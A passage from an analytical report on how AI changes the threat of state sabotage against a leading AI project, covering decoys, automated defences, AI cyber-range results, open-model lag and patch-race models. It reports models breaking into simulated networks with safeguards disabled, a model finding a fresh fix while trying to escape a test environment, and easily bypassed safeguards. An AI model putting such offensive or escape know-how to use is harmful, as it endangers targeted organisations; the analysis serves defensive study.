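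Decoys avoid much of the problem. Lee recommends planting fake passwords, accounts and servers, which AI agents have trouble telling from real ones. Employees have no reason to touch these decoys, so nearly every alarm from one is worth investigating. Decoys work less well against a rival with an insider who knows what is fake.

### When the response does the damage

An attacker who can take over several clusters in 13 hours leaves people little time to decide how to respond, so a project may want its AI to respond automatically. But an attacker can then try to trigger that response. CSET warns that attackers could cause false alarms to make defenders distrust their tools, and the National Academies warn that they could exploit automated decisions. If signs of tampering automatically pause a training run for half an hour, a rival that can fake those signs ten times a day would cut the project's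 training time by about a fifth without tampering with the model.

People can overreact as well. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because harmless test code that the agents had left behind looked just like real tools for hiding an intruder. After the same incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Both decisions were sensible and nobody had set out to provoke them, but a saboteur could provoke similar ones by leaving traces that take weeks to rule out.

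The project can limit this danger by choosing automatic responses that disrupt little work. With the 1,010 alarms a day in the earlier example, disconnecting one laptop for half an hour each time would lose about 505 laptop-hours a day. Pausing the whole training cluster for half an hour each time would require 505 hours of pauses a day, far more than the 24 available. ByteDance's system for hardware failures quickly replaces a whole group of suspect machines with spares that have already passed their checks, so removing healthy machines by mistake causes little disruption until the spares run out.

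The project can require a second check, such as repeating the suspicious calculation, before it stops a whole training run. This gives a real intruder more time, but the project can usually undo an hour of bad training. It can't undo the deletion of its last clean copy, so it makes sense to block deletions automatically at the first alarm and let people decide on any other response.

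## What has AI added to the attacker's side?

A rival can use AI too, and so far it has helped attackers most with studying a target, breaking in and moving between machines. The newest models can take over a simulated company network by themselves in less than a day. There is much less evidence that AI helps an attacker hide from alert defenders or do lasting damage, and a saboteur usually needs to do both.

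### What AI has sped up at each stage

Most intrusions go through five stages. The attacker studies the target, gets in, spreads to more valuable machines, stays hidden and then causes some effect, such as copying files or shutting a system down.

AI first helped attackers mainly with studying their targets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its 2024 assessment *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, expected AI to help attackers unevenly, with gains in reconnaissance and in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, noted that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units were using language models to process stolen mailboxes, translate documents and outline networks. A state that has stolen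 years of an AI company's email can now have a model read all of it.

AI also lets attackers react faster to newly published fixes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the security company asked an OpenAI model to escape a restricted environment. The model found a bug fix that developers had published 55 minutes before the test began, and identified that it might close a security hole still open in the environment's software. Even a few hours' delay in patching is risky against such an attacker. Criminals and spies have also begun to use AI to develop new exploits. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google has disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

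Once inside a network, an intruder has to try many possible routes to the next machine, a task suited to software that works quickly and without rest. In August 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks was investigating an attack in which someone used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one of its customers in under ten hours. Its threat intelligence team estimated that this would have taken at least ten days without AI (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*).

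AI has done less to keep intruders hidden. The tools now in common use set off many alarms, although future ones may be quieter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 small, separate tasks at least once. The tasks covered three areas, including evasion. Avoiding one alarm in a short test is much easier than avoiding all of them for months. AI may do more to hide the attacker's identity. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that AI undermines efforts to identify hacking groups by their methods. A saboteur who is harder to identify has less reason to fear retaliation.

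When Dubber and Lazar reviewed the evidence in mid-2025, they found that AI was weakest at the last stage of a cyberattack, producing the final effect. They judged that specialized AI tools could already carry out each earlier stage nearly independently, but that no AI could reliably decide what to do with the access it had gained. A year later, attackers were using AI at every stage, but Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks told reporters they were still doing so "piece by piece by piece".

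### Tests on simulated networks

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help.

To take over the small corporate network in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, completed 16 steps on average. A run with that model cost about $85, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the range.

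AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems of the kind that run power and cooling. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then finished the whole range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

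AISI had planted weaknesses in both ranges, and nobody was defending either range. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

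| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (corporate) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
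| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, could nearly complete The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the new range was harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

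Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies', had no cloud systems or real users, and wasn't monitored by a security team.

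Some of these limits matter less when the attacker is a state. A government that runs its own model, or a stolen one, can presumably remove the safeguards. A rival that broke in years ago starts with more access than AISI mistakenly gave the models. The test's lack of a security team matters much more, because a leading AI project will have people and AI watching its network. The test can't show whether either model would have gone unnoticed for 15 hours, let alone for the weeks that covert sabotage might take.

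Tests by other researchers also suggest that AI agents' success still depends heavily on the difficulty of the target. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested agents running on Opus 4.6 on two undefended networks. On the simulated network of a technology company, the agents took control of 11 of the 13 machines they found in just over four hours. On a military intelligence range with two critical infrastructure organizations, they needed several sessions, and in most of them they compromised only part of the network.

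For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network and scored them by what the network's own logs showed. Its Cyber Weapon Index averages a model's score for finding software flaws without the source code and its score for how far it gets through an attack. In the original results, which the firm has since updated with newer models, 17 of the 18 broke in and four took full control of the network, but the firm judged only Claude Mythos able to carry out a complete attack by itself. The firm sells cyber services and uses the results to urge the United States to build up its AI cyber offense and defense, so it benefits if readers find them alarming. Its count of how many models got how far is more useful than its conclusion that a critical threshold has passed.

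Irregular's tests on real software and hardware give the clearest sign that AI's hacking ability is still limited. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite. If a leading project has already removed the flaws that today's best models can find, a rival may need elite skill to find another.

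That limit may not last long. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At the February rate, a rival that spent nine months preparing an attack would finish with AI that could handle tasks almost four times as long as those AI could handle at the start.

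### Attacks in the real world

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen Hamilton calls the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organizations and gotten into a few. Claude sometimes produced passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Booz Allen Hamilton also says that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. Both cases suggest that states are already willing to use AI agents against other governments and large organizations, though neither case is known to have involved sabotage.

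The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had expected attacks like these. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported their warning in June that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expected AI to favor attackers for now, because autonomous defenses weren't mature enough to rely on.

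On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

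The agency had reached a similar conclusion in its annual review three weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing danger on flaws that organizations had tolerated for too long, which attackers can now find and exploit on an enormous scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The review also forecast that AI malware would probably hit UK infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). This is more worrying for an AI project's power company, which is slow to patch, than for the project itself.

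The NCSC described the Zero Energy result in December as a major step up in capability. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. But it warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, and expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the agency now wants organizations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours.

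The November and December statements are compatible. Most criminals use cheap tools on organizations with old weaknesses and don't need better ones, while the December statement concerns the best models available, working without safeguards. A state that wants to sabotage the leading AI project would use the best model it could get, so the November attacks probably understate what it could do. Those are also only the attacks that someone noticed, and a state's most careful operations are the least likely to be noticed.

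### Many weak targets or one strong one

A criminal gang that uses AI to attack 10,000 companies, with a 1% chance of success each time, gets about 100 victims, and it hardly matters to the gang that many of the other companies notice. A rival that wants to sabotage one AI project can't make up for failing there by succeeding against other targets.

More attempts can still help the rival, but every attempt also gives the defenders a chance to discover it. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *s* of success and a chance *c* of discovery, and that the rival continues until one of the two happens. Its chance of succeeding before discovery is:

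P(success before discovery) = s / (s + c)

| Attacker | Success per attempt (s) | Discovery per attempt (c) | Chance of success before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human team | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Fast but noisy AI | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| More skilled but noisy AI | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| More skilled and quiet AI | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |

The formula doesn't include the speed of the attempts. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the attacker reaches the same result sooner, which helps if the project is about to finish hardening its systems but doesn't otherwise improve the odds. Making each attempt harder to detect helps the attacker much more. The numbers are invented, but they show why the NCSC's finding that current tools are easy to detect matters so much for sabotage, and why a shift to stealthier tools would be a bad sign for the leading state.

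A rival may be able to try again after it is discovered. If it can start three separate operations through unrelated routes, its chance of at least one success with the noisy AI rises from 17% to 42%, provided that the defenders learn nothing useful from the failures. Each attempt also risks retaliation, so a state that expects little retaliation can gain more from noisy AI than a cautious one.

A careful intruder may be harder to notice when many other people are also attacking. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheap AI attacks will set off so many alarms that security processes that depend on human analysts will start to fail. A leading AI project could use AI to check these alarms, so it should cope better than most organizations.

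The corporate ranges also end when the model has taken over the network. A saboteur would still have to know which systems matter, where the engineers keep clean copies and what damage would take longest to repair. AI has made the clearest progress at breaking in, which is probably where the most capable states needed the least help. In the earlier example, a rival with a 90% chance of breaking in had a 16% chance of success overall. If AI made breaking in certain, that would rise only to 18%.

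But access won't stay that easy if the leader hardens its project. Suppose hardening would cut the rival's chance of breaking in from 90% to 20%, but only to 60% if the rival has better AI. The rival's overall chance of success would then be about 11% instead of 4%. In this case, AI mainly preserves a threat that hardening would otherwise have greatly reduced.

### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

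Irregular thinks most defenders have relied on attacker scarcity, the fact that sophisticated attacks need rare experts who can work on only a few targets at once. AI could change this by speeding up only the few steps that depend on specialists, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. Human attackers could do the rest and still attack many more targets.

Top state hackers would probably attack a leading AI project even without AI, but a state that gives routine espionage to AI can move more of its best people to the project it most wants to stop. These people can judge which damage would last, while AI helps them break in and search stolen documents for what they need to know. AI may therefore make a state more dangerous even if the AI can't carry out a whole attack on its own.

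AI may also give an attacker more knowledge of this target than of most others. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and the equipment that controlled them. Someone sabotaging a training run needs to know how engineers train large models, and AI companies are building models to do that work. A trailing rival with its own AI project also has chips, training code and experienced engineers. Before it touches the leader's systems, it can practice by tampering with its own small training runs and seeing which changes go unnoticed.

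The rival can't learn everything from this practice. The leader may use a different training method, and no model can work out from general knowledge where the leader keeps its saved copies or what habits its engineers have. A spy or an intruder has to collect those details. AI agents also improve quickly in the ranges partly because they see at once whether something worked. A saboteur who subtly corrupts a model's training rarely gets such quick feedback.

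Dubber and Lazar show how stolen information could fill part of this gap. In their imagined attack on an election commission, a possible future AI agent reads the commission's internal documents and works out when losing its records would do the most harm. Language models are best at reading and planning, so an agent with the right documents will probably be able to do this before long.

AISI's industrial range offers some support for this view, since a newer version of the same model was enough to finish it. But the range had an attack route built in and no operators who could notice a problem and switch to manual control. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment and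 insiders.

A more useful test would have the AI attack a copy of a working training cluster, with a security team on duty, and try to cause a month's delay. Researchers could then measure how often the defenders caught the attack and how long they took to recover. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would cover detection but not recovery time.

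Even if AI speeds up only the early stages, it could determine whether an attack comes in time. The rival in the earlier timing example needed nine months to prepare and was three months too late. Suppose six of those months went into getting in and spreading, and three into learning how the project worked and preparing lasting damage. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the rival needs only 3.6 months and is ready more than two months before the project is hardened. If the first part originally took three months and the second took six, the rival needs 6.3 months and is still about nine days too late.

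## Does a lead in AI bring a matching lead in cyber power?

How much AI helps a saboteur depends on how the rival's AI compares with the leader's. The leader may be only a few months ahead, and even a long lead in AI doesn't automatically make a country's systems safer or its hackers more dangerous. It does so only if the country's companies have the best models, its government can use them, its agencies have the skill and organization to use them well, and someone applies them to the systems that matter. Any of these conditions can be missing. For example, the project's power company may run old software that no AI has searched for flaws.

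### How far ahead the leader is

Most public estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

The best open model is about three months behind publicly available closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a broad index. On December 3 the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the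 lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap between open and closed models is probably larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months. The best open model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GLM-5.3 launched in mid-August, so it was four to five months behind at launch. By October the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

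The previous version, GLM-5.2, had similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

Models only a few months apart in general ability can differ greatly in their ability to exploit software. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But in a joint US and UK government test in July, it didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 exploit tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models did so in 20 on average. A trailing rival can also catch up suddenly. By early October, Anthropic had found that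 GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests and that its safeguards were easy to bypass (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*).

These estimates may understate or overstate the lead between states. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer. But China's government may also get access to Chinese models before their public release, which would make the lead shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. A Chinese agency could presumably have been using it weeks before the public could download it.

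### How a lead shrinks or grows

A trailing rival can catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. With only ordinary access to the better model and a large number of questions, the rival gains some of the leader's ability at a fraction of the cost. Keeping the best models internal protects a lead against distillation, but not against theft.

A rival that steals the leader's model weights catches up at once, but it needs enough chips to run the model at scale. It will fall behind again when the leader finishes its next model, unless it can steal that one too.

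Open release has a wider effect, because it also helps states that have no strong AI companies of their own. Russia, for example, can use the best open model without building, distilling or stealing anything, so it is about as far behind as that model is. AISI points out that developers can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, and that anyone can remove its safeguards. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. A US ban wouldn't have stopped Chinese companies from releasing their models.

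Restricting access to Mythos seems to have given defenders at least a few more months. The security writer Tom Uren argued in June 2026 that open models had made the restrictions pointless (Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*), but he was probably too early. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the best open model on cybersecurity at the time, was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

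Copying explains only part of the catching up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at building models and has worked on this series longer than almost anyone else in the industry. If so, stopping distillation and theft would lengthen the American lead but wouldn't stop China from following.

An intelligence recursion could lengthen the lead much more. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over research and makes progress ten times faster. A month later, the leader has made ten months of progress at the old speed and the rival has made one, so the rival is 15 months behind. If the leader doesn't release these models, public test results won't reflect the longer lead. But the rival could still erase the whole lead by stealing one set of weights, so a recursion also makes theft far more valuable.

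### What a weaker model can still find

A rival with weaker AI may not need to catch up if its AI can already find the flaws it needs. The best-known evidence comes from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws and so benefits if Anthropic's Mythos Preview model looks less special. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, describes a test of eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The flaw had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years and let a stranger take complete control of a machine over the network. All eight models spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

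But the models had a much easier job than Mythos. Fort gave them the one function that contained the flaw, explained how data from the network reached it, and asked whether it was secure. Mythos had to find that function in an enormous amount of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same objection and adds that the models got hints about what to look for.

The small models were also bad at recognizing safe code. Fort gave six of them the corrected version of the function, three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. At that rate, checking the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would produce more than 23,000 false reports. Only one of the eight models fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. None of the models found the trick Mythos used to turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, though some suggested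 other approaches that Fort didn't test.

*System Over Model* then describes Fort's attempt at the harder task. A simple program fed the kernel's files one at a time to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, and had the model check its own findings several times. The scan covered 7.5 million lines of code in ten hours, and the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the model's checks, and Fort used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 that looked most promising. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them.

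This is better evidence that weak models can find new flaws, but it doesn't show that they find as many as strong models do. Fort expects the scanner would miss most of the flaws AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL. When an outside researcher ran the scanner with two small open models on about 50 files, both models at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw (clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*).

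A state with good hackers could do Fort's review on a much larger scale. The method would work best on open-source software, because a rival would have to steal the leader's private code before reviewing it.

### How much time a lead buys

The earlier model of the race to find and fix flaws assumed that both sides got equally good AI at the same time. Now suppose that the leader gets a new model *L* months before the rival gets one as good, and that the rival can't find the flaw in question until then. As before, *a* and *d* are the monthly rates at which the attacker and the defender find a given flaw, and *P* is the patch delay in months. The share of flaws that the attacker finds while they are still open is:

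If L is greater than P: q = (a/(a + d)) × e^(−d(L − P))

If P is greater than L: q = 1 − (d/(a + d)) × e^(−a(P − L))

When the lead is longer than the patch delay, the leader has L − P months in which every flaw it finds will be fixed before the rival starts searching. The exponential in the first formula is the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed for that long, and a/(a + d) is the chance that the rival then finds it before the fix arrives. When the patch delay is longer than the lead, even a flaw the leader finds on the first day stays open for P − L months after the rival starts searching.

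If both sides search at a rate of 0.2, the attacker's share is:

| Lead (L) | Code fixed in 2 weeks | Code fixed in 3 months | Code fixed in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 73% | 92% |
| 3 months | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| 6 months | 17% | 27% | 73% |
| 12 months | 5% | 8% | 27% |

A lead therefore mainly protects code that the leader can repair faster than the rival catches up. With a six-month lead, the rival finds 17% of the flaws before they are fixed if fixes take two weeks, but 73% if they take nine months. For fixed search rates, the result depends only on the difference between the lead (L) and the patch delay (P), so cutting a month from the patch delay helps as much as adding a month to the lead, and is probably easier for most projects.

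Better AI makes this contrast much sharper. If both sides find flaws ten times faster, a six-month lead cuts the attacker's share to less than 0.001% for code fixed in two weeks, because the leader has time to find nearly every flaw before the rival can look. For code fixed in nine months, the share rises to 99.9%, because the rival has three months to exploit flaws that the leader has found but not yet fixed. This supports the closing-window argument for software that the project controls, but counts heavily against it for equipment whose makers take months to issue a fix.

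At the slower rate, a six-month lead isn't enough to protect even quickly repaired code. If the code has 20 independent flaws, as in the earlier example, the rival will almost certainly find at least one in time. The leader would need to be nearly two years ahead to cut that chance to 10%.

The model leaves out several things, most of which favor the attacker. The most important omission is the means of attack the rival already has. A flaw it found in 2025 and kept secret stays usable until the leader finds and fixes it. Stolen passwords and hidden accounts may still work even after the leader fixes the flaws.

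In the model, the rival also finds nothing before it catches up, which AISLE's results make hard to believe. If the rival's older AI and human experts instead find a given flaw at a rate of 0.05, a quarter of the new AI's rate, the attacker's share rises from 17% to about 29% with a six-month lead and two-week fixes. New code also weakens the protection. If a programmer adds a flaw four months into a six-month lead, the leader has only two months to find and fix it before the rival can find it, unless someone checks the code before it goes into use.

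Public fixes can also pass the leader's discoveries on to the rival. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. So a trailing rival may be able to exploit flaws without a model as good as the one that found them. A project's repairs to its own private code don't reveal flaws in this way, as long as the rival can't read them.

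### Who can use the best models

A leading AI company can use its newest model to defend its own systems without asking anyone's permission. Its government's access to the model matters more for protecting the power companies and suppliers the project depends on, and for any operation against the rival.

American government testers clearly have some access that customers don't normally get, because the closed models in the joint test of Kimi K3 had their safeguards switched off. But testing a model is very different from using it in secret operations. Private companies own the best American models, so an intelligence agency has to agree with a company on what it may do with the model, where it will run and who can see the requests. If reaching that agreement takes four months and the country's lead is six months, the agency has the advantage for only two.

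Chinese companies are private too, but a 2017 law obliges them to support the state's intelligence work. Both Chinese and American agencies can also download any open-weight model and run it without its developer knowing. So while an American agency is stuck in negotiations over a closed model, the best AI it can freely use might be Chinese.

States may still attack without the best model, because older AI is good enough for many targets. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

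### Skill and organization

In a study of AI and cyber conflict, Lohn examines whether advantage in cyberspace comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them. Booz Allen Hamilton makes the related argument that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because the danger comes from the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. This fits AISLE's results, in which a cheap model found real flaws when run inside a good program, with an expert reviewing the output.

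Some Chinese companies hope to make up for weaker models in this way. Zhou, the founder of the security company 360, said Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic ability but that China must not wait for them to catch up. 360 is building what Zhou calls a professional team instead of a single genius hacker, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. If a model that is 25% worse finds flaws 25% more slowly, its owner can match the better model by searching a third more. But extra searching won't find a flaw that the weaker model can't recognize at all.

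360 also says that its AI has found about 1,000 flaws, some of them at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*). But OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that other researchers dispute some of the finds or have received credit for them, and that experts think the system speeds up separate stages of the work without matching Mythos's reasoning. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

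Chinese law partly determines what happens to such flaws. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* explains that network operators in China who discover a flaw in a network product must report it to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform within two days. The rules have a defensive purpose, since operators must also act immediately to remedy the flaw, but they can give the state early knowledge of flaws that are still unfixed elsewhere. If a product's maker takes two weeks to release a fix, the ministry may know about the flaw for 12 days or more before the maker's customers can protect themselves. If the ministry shares these reports with China's security services, then every improvement in Chinese companies' AI gives those services more flaws to choose from.

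The United States has no equivalent rule for private companies. American companies have the better models and have used them to search much of the world's important software for flaws. They report what they find mainly to the people who maintain the software, which helps defense more than it helps American hackers. But responsibility for defense is scattered. Lohn notes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage most American critical infrastructure, so an agency that learns of a flaw in a water or power system often has to persuade someone else to fix it. China's system is probably better at collecting flaws quickly for the state, while the American system gets more flaws to the people who can fix them.

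Experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that a capable model takes time to change much in practice. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers it the first open model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. More than a month after its weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of any great effect. A wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still mostly held the earlier view but was nervous about it, and pointed out that someone who finds a flaw in Firefox still has to build a malicious website and get people to visit it. A state that has spent decades breaking into networks already knows how to do such things, so it can probably use a better model sooner than a newcomer can.

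### Disrupting the attacker first

The leader can also use its lead to attack the would-be saboteur. Lohn notes that national governments have the authority and capacity to break into rivals' networks. By doing so, governments can warn of an attacker's abilities and intentions, interrupt an attack under way, or prevent an expected one. American companies can't legally do this themselves, so using the lead this way depends on government agencies having the skill and good enough AI.

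Spying on the rival's hackers could help the project remove access they already have, which hardening does badly. An agency that reads the hackers' files may learn which of the project's accounts they control, and the project can then close those accounts without searching its whole network. The agency could also damage the servers the hackers work through or reveal their methods, which would force them to prepare again.

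This would lengthen the time the rival needs to prepare, but perhaps not by enough. In the earlier example, the rival with hidden access was ready to attack five and a half months before the project was hardened, so the leader would have to delay that rival by at least that long. Hackers can rent new servers within days. Replacing lost access to a well-defended project might take months, but a careful rival will keep some reserve access that its main teams don't know about.

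Disruption may also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A rival that finds American hackers in its cyber command's networks can't easily tell whether they are there to protect an AI project or to disarm the rival before an American bid for dominance. It might decide sooner that the project is intolerable, and attack with whatever access it has left before it loses that too. Quietly watching the rival's hackers carries less of this risk than damaging their systems, and still gives the project much of the warning it needs.

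## Which software must the project trust but cannot fix itself?

The project usually can't fix flaws in the closed programs that run its chips, servers and building, or in the online services its staff use, so it has to wait for the supplier. It can often fix a flaw in its own code the same day. Training a model also takes a great deal of software that other people wrote, but much of it is open source, so the project can at least repair its own copy.

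### What runs underneath a training run

When an engineer starts a training run, a job scheduler such as Slurm picks the machines. Each machine runs the Linux operating system and starts a Python program, which uses a framework such as PyTorch to do the training calculations. The framework passes these calculations to the chipmaker's driver, and a communication library moves results between thousands of chips. A small management chip on each server lets staff restart it or reinstall its software remotely. Controllers elsewhere in the building run the power and cooling.

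| Software | Who can read the source | Who can change it | Usual wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, PyTorch, Slurm, Nvidia's communication library | Anyone | The project, in its own copy | Hours to days |
| Packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python | Usually anyone | The project, in its own copy | Hours to days |
| Chip drivers | Anyone, for some parts | Mostly the chipmaker | Weeks to months |
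| Cloud and office services | The provider | The provider | Hours to months |
| Server management chips | Usually only the maker | The chip and server makers | Months |
| Building controls | Usually only the maker | The maker | About six months |

The waits are rough estimates, except for the last, which is RAND's average for industrial control systems. The waits also vary by company. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can read and change more of this software than a company that buys its chips from Nvidia.

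The management chips are an especially attractive target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them worldwide. An attacker who controls such a chip may be able to control the server no matter how well engineers have secured its operating system, and one flaw could expose thousands of identical servers. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymously. A former Israeli military cyber operator told them that nobody was trying to build AI companies a set of software that was secure from end to end. That was in early 2025, before these companies began using AI to repair their systems on a large scale.

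### Flaws, malicious updates and suppliers' accounts

Outside software can let an attacker in through a programming mistake, a tampered update, or the supplier's access to the project's systems.

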